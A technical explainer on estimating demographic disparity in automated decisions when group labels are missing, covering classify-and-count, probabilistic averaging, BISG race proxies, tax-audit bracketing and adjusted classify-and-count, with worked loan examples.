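# Estimating demographic parity without stored group labels: adjusted counting and EM prevalence estimation

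## Demographic parity and the missing group label

Demographic parity is a criterion of fairness for systems that make decisions about people. A system satisfies it when every group receives the favourable decision, for instance a loan or a job interview, at the same rate. Demographic disparity is the size of the departure from parity. With two groups, numbered 1 and 0, it is the difference

$$\delta = r_1 - r_0, \qquad r_s = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s),$$

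where $S$ is a person's group, $\hat{Y}=1$ is the favourable decision, and the group rate $r_s$ is the share of group $s$ that receives it. Disparity runs from −1 to +1. It is zero under parity and negative when group 1 fares worse. Sign conventions vary: Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, subtract the disadvantaged group's rate from the advantaged group's, so that a positive number means harm to the disadvantaged.

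An auditor who knows each person's group and the decision made about them can find the disparity by counting. Often the group column does not exist, so the auditor has to estimate the disparity. One approach uses quantification, a branch of machine learning that studies the make-up of whole sets. The share of a set that belongs to group 1 is the set's prevalence, and a quantifier estimates this share without needing a correct label for each member. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, showed that an auditor can treat measuring demographic disparity as a quantification problem. The quantifiers they tried included adjusted classify-and-count, which corrects a raw count for known error rates, and a method based on expectation-maximisation, which revises its estimate repeatedly until it settles.

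Most institutions that run fairness audits lack complete demographic data, according to Tomar (2025) in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*. Sometimes the law prevents them from collecting it. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask a credit applicant's race or sex, according to *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the examination manual of the FDIC, a bank regulator. Where no law forbids the question, Fabris and colleagues point to data minimisation (collecting no more personal data than a service needs) and to companies' fear of bad press. People also decline to answer. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) report in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that US health plans lack race and ethnicity data on most of their members, partly because collection is expensive and partly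 because patients fear discrimination. Researchers have been slow to address missing labels. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) found that earlier surveys had concentrated on methods that assume full demographic information.

### From group shares to group rates

The audited model is the deployed classifier under examination, such as a bank's loan model. Its decisions sort the applicants into two decision cells, the approved and the denied. The bank knows the overall approval rate, $a$, from these decisions, but not the prevalence of group 1 among the approved, $\pi_A$, or among the denied, $\pi_D$.

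Bayes' rule turns these prevalences into the group rates. The probability of approval given membership of group 1 is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1) = \frac{P(S=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1)\,P(\hat{Y}=1)}{P(S=1)}.$$

The first factor on top is $\pi_A$ and the second is $a$. The denominator is the prevalence of group 1 among all applicants, $\pi$, and this is an average of the two cells weighted by their size: $\pi = a\,\pi_A + (1-a)\,\pi_D$. A group's rate therefore equals its prevalence among the approved, times the overall approval rate, divided by its prevalence among everyone:

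$$r_1 = \frac{a\,\pi_A}{a\,\pi_A + (1-a)\,\pi_D}, \qquad r_0 = \frac{a\,(1-\pi_A)}{a\,(1-\pi_A) + (1-a)\,(1-\pi_D)}.$$

Only $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are unknown on the right-hand side, so the audit requires just two prevalence estimates, one per decision cell. The auditor does not need to know any individual's group.

Suppose that 10,000 people apply and the model approves 4,000 of them. Group 1 makes up 20% of the approved and 40% of the denied. The full table, which the auditor never sees, is this:

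| | Group 1 | Group 0 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Denied | 2,400 | 3,600 | 6,000 |
| Total | 3,200 | 6,800 | 10,000 |
| Group rate | 25.0% | 47.1% | 40.0% |

Group 1 is 32% of all applicants, so its rate is 0.20 × 0.40 / 0.32, or 25.0%. Group 0's rate is 0.80 × 0.40 / 0.68, or 47.1%. The disparity is −22.1 percentage points. Some audits instead give the ratio of the two rates, which is 0.53 here.

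Note that 20% and 40% are not the group rates, and that the 20-point gap between them is not the disparity. They answer a different question (who is in each pile, as opposed to what happens to each group). The two gaps are closely tied, though. Subtracting one rate from the other and simplifying gives

$$\delta = \frac{a(1-a)}{\pi(1-\pi)}\,(\pi_A - \pi_D).$$

So parity holds exactly when group 1 has the same prevalence in both cells, provided that the model approves some people and denies others and that both groups are present. The formula also shows how errors in the prevalence estimates affect the estimated disparity. If a quantifier put group 1 at 22% of the approved instead of 20%, and got the denied right, the estimated disparity would be −19.6 points, which is off by about 2.5 points. Errors in opposite directions in the two cells add up, but much of a shared error cancels. If the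 quantifier overstated both cells by five points, at 25% and 45%, the estimate would be −20.6 points.

The denominator $\pi(1-\pi)$ is small when one group is rare, so the same error in a prevalence estimate then has a larger effect on the result. To keep the division stable, Fabris and colleagues smooth each estimate slightly towards the prevalence in the corresponding cell of their labelled data, giving that prevalence the weight of one extra person. This changes almost nothing in a cell of 4,000 people, but it matters when a cell holds only a handful and the raw estimate is zero.

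The restriction to two groups keeps the explanation simple. For attributes with more values, an auditor can estimate one prevalence per group in each cell. Tomar defines the disparity in that case as the largest difference between any two groups' rates.

### What the disparity measures

An auditor can compute demographic disparity from each person's decision and group, without knowing whether the decision was right. Other common criteria require that knowledge. The true positive rate disparity compares approval rates among applicants who would repay, and equalised odds adds the same comparison among applicants who would default. The Bayes step works for these criteria too. Fabris and colleagues show that an auditor can compute them from the prevalence of each group in suitable subsets of the data. But to form the subsets, the auditor must know who would have repaid, and a bank learns this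 only about the people to whom it lent, who are not a random sample of all applicants. Fabris and colleagues confined their detailed study to demographic disparity for this reason.

A drawback of demographic parity is that it ignores differences in qualification. Kallus and colleagues note that researchers often consider true positive rate disparity more relevant when a characteristic such as creditworthiness should affect the decision, because that measure compares equally qualified people.

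A gap alone therefore does not prove discrimination. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two invented lending policies. In both examples, 70 of 100 people in the advantaged group live in a high-income neighbourhood, compared with 30 of 100 in the disadvantaged group. The first policy approves every high-income applicant and no low-income applicant, regardless of race, which produces approval rates of 70% and 30%, a 40-point gap. The second policy favours the disadvantaged group at each income level. It approves 80% of that group's high-income applicants and 30% of its low-income applicants, compared with 70% and 20% for the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group's overall approval rate is still ten points lower, at 45% compared with 55%, because more of its members have low incomes.

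Whether such a gap is wrongful depends on the law and the ethics of the case. US doctrine separates disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of their group, from disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral policy burdens one group more than others. A demographic disparity bears most directly on disparate impact, whose standing in US lending is now in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported in April that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer credit, will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration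 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), an announcement for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund.

### The three datasets

The two prevalences have to come from somewhere. Fabris and colleagues set out the problem with three separate collections of records.

| Dataset | What it holds | Group label |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of the audited model | Features and true outcomes, usually for many people | May be absent |
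| Auxiliary sample | Features and group, usually for few people | Present |
| Deployment data | Features and the model's decisions | May be absent |

Features are the attributes that the model takes as input, such as income and occupation. The bank can build its model and decide applications without ever learning anyone's race. But it still needs the middle row, a source of group labels. Unlabelled data alone do not identify the group rates, because many different rates fit the same records equally well.

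In the running example, the auditor knows from the decisions alone that the model approved 4,000 people and denied 6,000. These totals are consistent with any split of the approved and denied applicants between the groups. Suppose the auditor also learns from a census that 3,200 of the applicants belong to group 1. The number of group 1 members among the approved could still be anything from 0 to 3,200, so group 1's approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the disparity could be anywhere from −58.8 to +88.2 points. More applicants would not help, because the row and column totals of a two-by-two table leave one of its inner counts free to vary.

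A labelled source can also contain too little information to identify the disparity. Kallus and colleagues studied an auditor with two unconnected datasets, one with decisions and the other with group labels, that share only some proxy variables such as surname and postcode. They proved that the disparity cannot be identified whenever, for some share of the population, the proxies leave both the decision and the group uncertain. It can be identified if the proxies fully determine either the decision or the group, or if decision and group are independent among people with the same proxies. They think this independence assumption is too unrealistic for most uses, since a surname and an address rarely capture everything that links race to a lending decision.

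An audit from inside the company avoids this problem more easily. The auxiliary sample in such an audit contains the features that the audited model uses, so the auditor can run the model on the labelled people and see each person's decision alongside their group. These decisions split the auxiliary sample into approved and denied cells. Fabris and colleagues build a separate quantifier from each cell and apply it to the matching cell of the deployment data.

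Outside auditors are often worse placed, since they may see only the model's outputs and a public table, such as one of occupation by ethnicity. For this case, *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) computes every joint distribution compatible with the partial tables, which gives a range of possible disparities. In 25,000 simulated audits with three yes-or-no variables, the range always contained the true disparity. Averaging over the compatible distributions gave a less dependable estimate. Its mean error was only −0.002, but the errors had a spread of 0.151, and 15 points is two-thirds of the whole disparity in the loan example.

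When an auxiliary sample records both decisions and groups, an auditor can compute the disparity directly from it, without a quantifier, if the labelled people are a large random draw from the applicants. They seldom are. Fabris and colleagues suggest interviews, voluntary customer surveys and data gathered for other purposes as sources, and people who answer a survey about their ethnicity may differ from those who ignore it. Tomar notes that in some settings the chance of a missing label depends on the group. Populations also change between the survey and the audit. In the quantification literature, carrying over the auxiliary sample's prevalences is the trivial baseline that a genuine quantifier ought to beat whenever the two populations differ.

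### Group classifiers, calibration and shift

Most quantifiers start from a group classifier, a model that predicts a person's group from other features. It outputs either a label (1 or 0) or the probability that the person belongs to group 1. It does not predict creditworthiness, and the bank does not use it to make decisions.

Two rates describe the accuracy of a group classifier that outputs labels. Its true positive rate is the share of group 1 members it labels 1, and its false positive rate is the share of group 0 members it labels 1. The auditor estimates both from people in the auxiliary sample whose records were not used to fit the classifier. These rates are distinct from the audited model's true positive rate, which concerns loans and repayment rather than group membership.

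The relevant property for a classifier that gives probabilities is calibration. A group classifier is calibrated on a set of people if, among those it gives probability $p$, a share $p$ belong to group 1. Moreo (2025) stresses in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that calibration is different from accuracy. Someone with a calibrated score of 0.6 still has a 40% chance of being in the other group. Calibration also depends on the set of people considered. A classifier that gave every loan applicant the probability 0.32 would be perfectly calibrated on all 10,000 applicants. But averaging its probabilities within each decision cell would put group 1 at 32% of both the approved and the denied, and the auditor would report a disparity of zero.

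*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) contrasts two relevant ways in which an auxiliary sample can differ from the deployment data. Below, $P$ denotes probabilities in the auxiliary sample, $Q$ denotes those in the deployment data, and $X$ denotes the features.

Under prior probability shift, also called label shift, the group shares change, $P(S) \neq Q(S)$, while the distribution of features within each group stays the same, $P(X \mid S) = Q(X \mid S)$. For example, group 1 might make up 35% of the approved people in the survey and 20% of the approved applicants, with the approved members of each group having the same mix of incomes and postcodes in both. The group classifier's true and false positive rates then carry over, because each depends only on the distribution of features within one group. Its calibration does not, because group 1 is now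 rarer, so a given postcode is weaker evidence of belonging to group 1 than it was in the survey.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of features changes, $P(X) \neq Q(X)$, but the probability of group membership given the features stays the same, $P(S \mid X) = Q(S \mid X)$. For example, a bank may draw more applicants from one part of town while the group composition of each street stays the same. Group probabilities that were correct for each street remain correct, but the two error rates may change because each group's applicants now come from a different mix of streets. The choice of quantifier depends on which of the two patterns holds, and an auditor with no group labels in the deployment data cannot check this directly.

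## Counting predicted groups directly

The simplest way to estimate the prevalence of group 1 in a decision cell is to run the group classifier on everyone in the cell. Classify and count (CC) uses the share of people the classifier labels 1 as the estimate. Probabilistic classify and count (PCC) averages the classifier's predicted probabilities of group 1 instead. Neither method corrects the classifier's errors, which may not average out as the deployment data grow.

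### Classify and count

If group 1 has prevalence $\pi$ in a cell, the share of people labelled 1 tends towards

$$\hat{\pi}^{\,CC} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR},$$

where TPR and FPR are the group classifier's true and false positive rates in that cell. The first term covers the group 1 members whom the classifier recognises, and the second covers the group 0 members whom it mislabels. CC therefore gets the prevalence right only when the two kinds of error happen to balance in number.

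Suppose that the bank's group classifier has rates of 0.60 and 0.05 among the approved, and 0.85 and 0.25 among the denied. Rates could differ in this way if the classifier relied heavily on postcode. Group 1 members in richer, mostly group 0 areas would be likelier to get loans, and the classifier would also be likelier to take them for group 0. The counts are then:

| | Approved | Denied |
|---|---|---|
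| Group 1 members labelled 1 | 480 of 800 | 2,040 of 2,400 |
| Group 0 members labelled 1 | 160 of 3,200 | 900 of 3,600 |
| Everyone labelled 1 | 640 of 4,000 | 2,940 of 6,000 |
| Prevalence according to CC | 16% | 49% |
| True prevalence | 20% | 40% |

With 16% and 49% in place of the true prevalences, Bayes' rule gives group rates of 17.9% and 52.3%. The estimated disparity is −34.5 points, compared with a true disparity of −22.1 points.

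CC exaggerates the disparity here because the error rates differ between the cells. If they were 0.80 and 0.15 in both, CC would estimate prevalences of 28% and 41% and a disparity of only −13.6 points. Errors that are independent of the decision given the true group mix the two groups together, which always brings their estimated rates closer.

Chen and colleagues analysed the same calculation under another name. Their threshold estimator assigns each person to a group when the classifier's probability passes a cut-off, and then compares approval rates between the assigned groups. In the example the classifier labels 3,580 people 1, of whom the bank approved 640, which again gives 17.9%. They also proposed a weighted estimator, which counts a person with probability 0.3 as three-tenths of a group 1 member. Fabris and colleagues proved that the threshold estimator is CC followed by Bayes'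 rule, and that the weighted estimator is PCC followed by Bayes' rule. To see why, let $w_i$ be person $i$'s label or probability and let $n$ be the number of people. Then

$$\hat{r}_1 = \frac{a\,\hat{\pi}_A}{\hat{\pi}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \hat{Y}_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \hat{Y}_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The right-hand side is the threshold estimator if the $w_i$ are labels and everyone gets one, and the weighted estimator if the $w_i$ are probabilities. Chen and colleagues also consider cut-offs above one half, which leave people with middling probabilities unlabelled and drop them from the calculation.

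### When labels exaggerate a disparity

CC greatly overestimates the disparity under both of the invented lending policies described earlier. Most people in the high-income neighbourhood are advantaged, so a classifier that uses only the neighbourhood, with a cut-off of one half, labels everyone there advantaged and everyone else disadvantaged. The first policy approves all high-income applicants and nobody else, so the labelled groups have approval rates of 100% and 0%. CC therefore estimates a disparity of 100 points, when the true disparity is 40. The second policy favours the disadvantaged group at each income level, and the labelled groups have approval rates of 73% and 27%. CC estimates a disparity of 46 points, when the true disparity is 10.

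Chen and colleagues derived a general formula for this error. They write it with three coefficients, but the terms collect into two:

$$\hat{r}_1 - r_1 \;\to\; f\,(B - A) \;-\; m\,(M - A).$$

Here $A$ is the approval rate among group 1 members whom the classifier labels 1, $B$ is the rate among group 0 members whom it labels 1, and $M$ is the rate among group 1 members whom it labels 0. The weight $f$ is the share of people labelled 1 who belong to group 0, and $m$ is the share of group 1 members who are labelled 0. The formula for group 0 is the same with 0 and 1 swapped.

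In the loan example, $A$ is 19%, $B$ is 15% and $M$ is 47%. The missed members of group 1 did much better than the recognised ones, and leaving them out accounts for about six of the seven points by which CC understates group 1's rate. Chen and colleagues expect this pattern wherever location predicts both race and income. Minority applicants in mostly white areas tend to be better off, so a proxy based on location misses many of the successful ones.

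### Averaging probabilities

PCC uses no cut-offs, and its error has a single source. Let $Z$ be the proxy features that the group classifier uses, and let $p(Z)$ be the share of group 1 among people in the deployment data with those features. Assume the classifier outputs exactly $p(Z)$, so it is calibrated for every combination of features.

With enough data, PCC's estimate of group 1's rate tends to $E[p(Z)\hat{Y}]/\pi$, where $\pi$ is now the prevalence among all applicants. The true rate is $E[S\hat{Y}]/\pi$. Among people who share the same features, the numerators differ by

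$$E[S\hat{Y}\mid Z] - p(Z)\,E[\hat{Y}\mid Z] = \mathrm{Cov}(S,\hat{Y}\mid Z),$$

which is the covariance between group and decision given the features. Averaging over everyone gives the error in group 1's rate. The error in group 0's rate has the opposite sign and $1-\pi$ in the denominator, so for the disparity

$$\hat{\delta} - \delta \;\to\; -\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(S,\hat{Y}\mid Z)]}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

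PCC is therefore right when group and decision are uncorrelated among people with the same proxy features. If $r_s(Z)$ is the approval rate of group $s$ among people with features $Z$, the covariance equals $p(Z)\,(1-p(Z))\,[r_1(Z)-r_0(Z)]$. PCC assigns the same approval rate to everyone with the same features, whatever their group, so it misses any disparity between groups among those people. The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero where the features determine the group completely and largest where they make both groups equally likely.

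The first lending policy depends only on the neighbourhood, so neighbours from different groups are treated alike and PCC gives the correct 40 points. The second favours disadvantaged applicants over their neighbours, and PCC gives 18.4 points instead of 10, which is still too high but much closer than the 46 points from CC.

More often, the disadvantaged group also does worse than its neighbours, and PCC then understates the disparity. Suppose the bank's 10,000 applicants live in two neighbourhoods of equal size, North and South, and the group classifier uses only an applicant's neighbourhood to predict their group.

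| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 applicants approved | 300 of 800 | 500 of 2,400 |
| Group 0 applicants approved | 2,300 of 4,200 | 900 of 2,600 |
| Share in group 1 | 16% | 48% |
| Overall approval rate | 52% | 28% |

These figures add up to the same totals as before, with a true disparity of −22.1 points. PCC gives every northerner a probability of 0.16 and every southerner 0.48. Averaged within the decision cells, these probabilities put group 1 at 27.2% of the approved and 35.2% of the denied, for a disparity of −8.8 points. Three-fifths of the gap has disappeared, although the probabilities are perfectly calibrated for each neighbourhood. (CC could not produce an estimate at all with a cut-off of one half, because it would label nobody as group 1.)

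### Why an internal auditor is better placed

The covariance term vanishes if the group classifier uses every feature that the audited model uses. Suppose that the model computes its decision from features $X$ by a fixed rule, $\hat{Y} = h(X)$, and that $Z$ includes all of $X$. People with identical $Z$ then receive the same decision, and a constant has zero covariance with any variable, so the error is zero. This holds even if the model is grossly unfair or the features predict the group poorly. Chen and colleagues checked the result by simulating approvals that depended only on an applicant's income decile and predicting race from the same decile. PCC recovered the disparity.

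A company auditing its own model has these features, but an outsider with only names and addresses does not. If the model uses income and repayment history, two neighbours with the same surname can receive different decisions, and those decisions may still be correlated with race.

The internal auditor can lose this advantage if loan officers override the model after an interview, because the decision then depends on something outside $X$ and the covariance can return. The argument also assumes that the probabilities are correct for the people in the deployment data. They may be wrong if the group classifier was built from a small or unrepresentative auxiliary sample, whichever features it uses.

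### Results on mortgage data

Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Mortgage lenders, unlike most others, must report applicants' race, so the researchers could compare the estimates with the true disparities. Public mortgage records omit surnames, so they used the racial composition of each applicant's census tract, a small statistical area, as the proxy.

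CC underestimated the approval rates of Black and Hispanic applicants and got the white rate about right, so it overstated the disparities. PCC understated them, as the covariance formula predicts when white applicants have a higher approval rate than Black or Hispanic applicants in the same tract. Most people in the data lived in tracts where this was true.

The size of CC's error depended strongly on the cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and tended to increase the overestimate. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that low cut-offs are better, because the error at 0.5 was smaller only because two opposing errors partly cancelled. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, CC could err in either direction and PCC was only slightly too low. These applicants live in more mixed areas, and their incomes differ less from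 those of white applicants. The direction of CC's error is therefore hard to predict for a new group or market. The direction of PCC's error is easier to predict if the auditor has some outside knowledge of how neighbours of different groups fare.

### Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding

In the United States, group probabilities usually come from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which predicts race from a surname and an address. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) lists health care and lending among the fields that use BISG to measure disparities.

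1. Look up the surname in census tables to find the share of people with that name who belong to each race.
2. Match the address to a census area and find what fraction of each race's national population lives there.
3. For each race, multiply the two numbers, then divide by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

In symbols, for race $r$, surname $s$ and area $g$,

$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}.$$

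Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname are Black, and that a Black person is four times as likely as anyone else to live in a certain tract. The probability that someone with that surname in that tract is Black is then 0.3 × 4 / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7), or 63%.

The multiplication assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) doubt this in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, because people tend to live near demographically similar people. They also note that the census undercounts minority groups and that its surname tables omit names with fewer than 100 bearers, many of which belong to minorities. Greengard and Gelman replace the independence assumption with joint counts of surnames and places from state voter files.

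The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described its use of BISG for loans other than mortgages in *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014), citing research that found the combined proxy more accurate than surname or address alone. According to Chen and colleagues, the method supported a $98 million fine against a large car lender. The case was controversial, partly because studies had found that BISG overstated true disparities. Chen and colleagues attribute that finding at least largely to the use of cut-offs.

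Without cut-offs, BISG is likely to err the other way and underestimate the disparity. Like Kallus and colleagues, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) doubt, in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, that a surname and an address are enough to meet the zero-covariance condition in lending. They cite Greenwald and co-authors' study of small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019. The estimated disparity in approval rates was 1.4 points using PCC with BISG probabilities, compared with 2.3 points when the researchers inferred race from images.

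### Bracketing the disparity in US tax audits

A biased estimator can still help bound the true disparity if the direction of its error is known. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, combined PCC with a second estimator that errs in the opposite direction, so the true disparity lies between the two estimates. They used data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, which does not collect taxpayers' race. Audits are unwelcome, so a positive disparity in this study means that Black taxpayers fared worse.

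They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black with a version of BISG that adds first name as a third factor. First names came from mortgage applications, surnames from the census, and locations from census block groups, which typically hold 600 to 3,000 people. All three were available for 73% of returns, and for the rest the researchers used whichever of the three they had.

The second estimator fits a straight line to the decisions plotted against the group probabilities. The line's height at probability 0 estimates the rate for one group and its height at probability 1 estimates the rate for the other, so its slope estimates the disparity. This works if the decision rate within each group does not vary with the probability. In general, the error is

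$$\hat{\delta}_{\text{line}} - \delta \;\to\; \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}, p \mid S)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}.$$

This formula uses the covariance between the decision and the group probability $p$ among people of the same true group. PCC's formula uses the covariance between the decision and the true group among people with the same features (or, equivalently on average, the same $p$). PCC's error has a minus sign and the line's does not, so the two estimates bracket the true disparity when both covariances have the same sign. PCC is too low and the line too high if both are positive, and the reverse holds if both are negative.

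Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect two positive covariances. Marriage rates differ by race, and unmarried people who claim benefits for children may face more tax audits. Names and addresses do not fully capture household structure, so Black taxpayers would probably have a higher audit rate than others with the same predicted probability of being Black. Some research also links more distinctively Black names to lower socioeconomic status. Because audit rates fall as income rises over part of the income range, a higher predicted probability could be associated with more audits even among Black taxpayers.

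They then tested the signs of both covariances by matching taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which records race. About 2.5 million records matched, and both covariances were positive, with p-values below 0.01. Voter files from six other states gave similar results.

Nationally, PCC estimated an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. The linear estimator gave 1.71% and 0.36%. The disparity therefore lay between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, and Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The table shows these bounds, in percentage points, alongside the disparities the researchers counted directly in North Carolina, before and after reweighting the sample to resemble the country. EITC stands for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers.

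| Taxpayers | PCC, national | Line, national | North Carolina count | Reweighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Claiming the EITC | 1.95 | 2.89 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Not claiming it | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The bracket is least well supported in the last row, which covers people who did not claim the credit. For them, the researchers could not establish the sign of the second covariance, and the North Carolina disparity exceeds the national upper estimate. The bracket is better supported for the whole population and for EITC claimants, but it still depends on whether the signs found among matched voters hold for the rest of the country.

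The width of the bracket depends on how well the proxy separates the groups. Elzayn and colleagues show that PCC's estimate equals the line's estimate multiplied by $\mathrm{Var}(p)/[\pi(1-\pi)]$, a factor between 0 and 1. In the tax data this factor was about 0.6. When they predicted race from location alone, the bracket widened and ran from 0.70 to 1.74 points. In the North and South example the factor is only 0.12, and the line gives a disparity of −75 points and an impossible approval rate of −11% for group 1. The bracket from −75 to −8.8 contains the true disparity of −22.1, but it would be of little use to an auditor.

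Still, the sign conditions add a lot of precision. Bounds like those Kallus and colleagues derived allow every joint distribution that fits the observed data. Elzayn and colleagues could not even tell from such bounds which group had the higher audit rate in the tax data.

Some researchers go further and use the line, or a close variant of it, to produce a single estimate. Fisher and colleagues prove that it converges on the true rates if the group probabilities are calibrated and the proxy features are unrelated to the decision among people of the same race. Location often violates the second condition. They cite a simulation by Pace in which the line was accurate when a lender charged a fee according to race, but materially wrong when the fee depended on the median income of the applicant's neighbourhood. To avoid this problem, they drop the address and predict race from surname alone,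 which makes the estimates noisier. On 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 2.2 points with their approach, compared with 10.6 with PCC and standard BISG. Part of the gain came from a better starting estimate of each race's share at different incomes. The test was also semi-synthetic, so it is weaker evidence than a test on entirely real records.

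In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed* (2024), McCartan, Fisher and colleagues built a Bayesian method on a similar assumption about surnames. On North Carolina's voter file, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

### Using the decision as a feature

Another way to remove the covariance is to give the group classifier the decision as an input. A loan denial, for example, is evidence about the applicant's group if the groups have different approval rates. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call a group classifier that uses such evidence a contextual proxy.

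In the North and South example, an auditor with suitable labelled data could compute group 1's share separately for approved and denied applicants. Group 1 makes up 11.5% of approved northerners and 35.7% of approved southerners. Weighting these shares by the 2,600 approvals in the North and 1,400 in the South gives exactly 20%. The same calculation for denied applicants gives 40%, and the disparity is −22.1 points, although the auditor still knows only each individual's neighbourhood and decision.

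This works only if the average probability within each decision cell equals the true prevalence there, a property that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call mean consistency. They prove that the estimated group rates then converge to the true ones. Mean consistency is a weaker requirement than calibration for every combination of features, because errors can cancel within a cell. Errors in prevalence affect the estimates more for small groups. If a group's overall share is fixed, an error of one percentage point in its prevalence among the approved changes its estimated approval rate by $a/\pi$ percentage points. That is 1.25 points in the loan example, but it would be 8 points for a group that made up 5% of applicants.

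They propose two ways to build a contextual proxy. The first, cBISG, modifies the location part of BISG. For each area and each outcome, it starts from the census counts by race, scales them down by a factor the auditor chooses, and adds the counts from a labelled sample. If the sample has nobody in an area, cBISG uses only the census figures there. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to both place and outcome among people of the same race. The second, MICSG, feeds the BISG probabilities, the outcome and other features such as income into an ordinary machine-learning model that predicts race.

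In a test on about 1.46 million mortgage applications from five eastern states, with location standing in for full BISG, MICSG estimated approval rates more accurately than PCC with standard probabilities for all four racial groups studied. The improvement was greatest for Black and Hispanic applicants. In a test on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, with party membership in place of a loan decision, cBISG reproduced the racial make-up of each party almost exactly, while estimates from standard BISG and two of its variants were consistently too high or consistently too low for a given race and party.

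These tests favoured the contextual proxies because the researchers trained on 70% of the mortgage records and half of the voter records, then evaluated on the rest. An auditor with a random labelled sample of that size could calculate the disparity directly. If the auditor had only a small auxiliary sample from a different population, the group shares learned for each decision might be wrong for the deployment data, and averaging them would carry the error into the estimate.

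## Adjusted classify-and-count

Adjusted classify-and-count (ACC) uses the group classifier's error rates to remove the bias of CC. It starts from the previous section's formula for the share $c$ of a large cell that the classifier labels 1:

$$c = \pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

The auditor can count $c$ in the deployment data and estimate the two rates from people whose group is on record. That leaves the prevalence $\pi$ as the only unknown. Collecting terms gives $c - \text{FPR} = \pi\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$, so

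$$\hat{\pi}^{\,ACC} = \frac{c - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

In a cell with no group 1 members, the classifier would label a share FPR of the people 1. In a cell with only group 1 members, it would label a share TPR. ACC measures how far the observed share lies between these two ends. Among the bank's approved applicants the ends are 5% and 60%, and the classifier labels 16% of people 1. Among the denied, the ends are 25% and 85%, and it labels 49%. The estimates are

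$$\hat\pi_A = \frac{0.16-0.05}{0.55} = 0.20, \qquad \hat\pi_D = \frac{0.49-0.25}{0.60} = 0.40.$$

Both are correct, and applying Bayes' rule to them gives the true group rates of 25.0% and 47.1%. The disparity is −22.1 points, whereas CC gave −34.5. ACC corrects only the total, without identifying which people the classifier mislabelled, so the 320 approved members of group 1 who were labelled as group 0 keep their wrong labels.

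The error rates have to come from the auxiliary sample, which need not have the same group shares as the deployment data. Suppose the bank has surveyed 1,000 people and run its loan model on them, with these results:

| | Approved | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 members labelled 1 | 84 of 140 | 255 of 300 |
| Group 0 members labelled 1 | 13 of 260 | 75 of 300 |
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.85 |
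| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Prevalence of group 1 in the sample | 35% | 50% |

Group 1 answered the survey more readily than group 0, so it makes up 44% of the sample but only 32% of the applicants. Computing the disparity directly from the sample would give −14.6 points. ACC gives −22.1 points because it takes only the error rates from the sample, not the prevalences.

ACC works under prior probability shift within each cell. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, shows that ACC is then Fisher consistent, meaning that it returns the true prevalence when applied to the whole population instead of a finite sample.

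### Origins in disease screening

Epidemiologists used the correction decades before machine learning researchers did, to estimate how common a disease was from the results of an imperfect test. Having the disease corresponds to belonging to group 1, and the test corresponds to the group classifier. Epidemiologists call the true positive rate sensitivity and one minus the false positive rate specificity.

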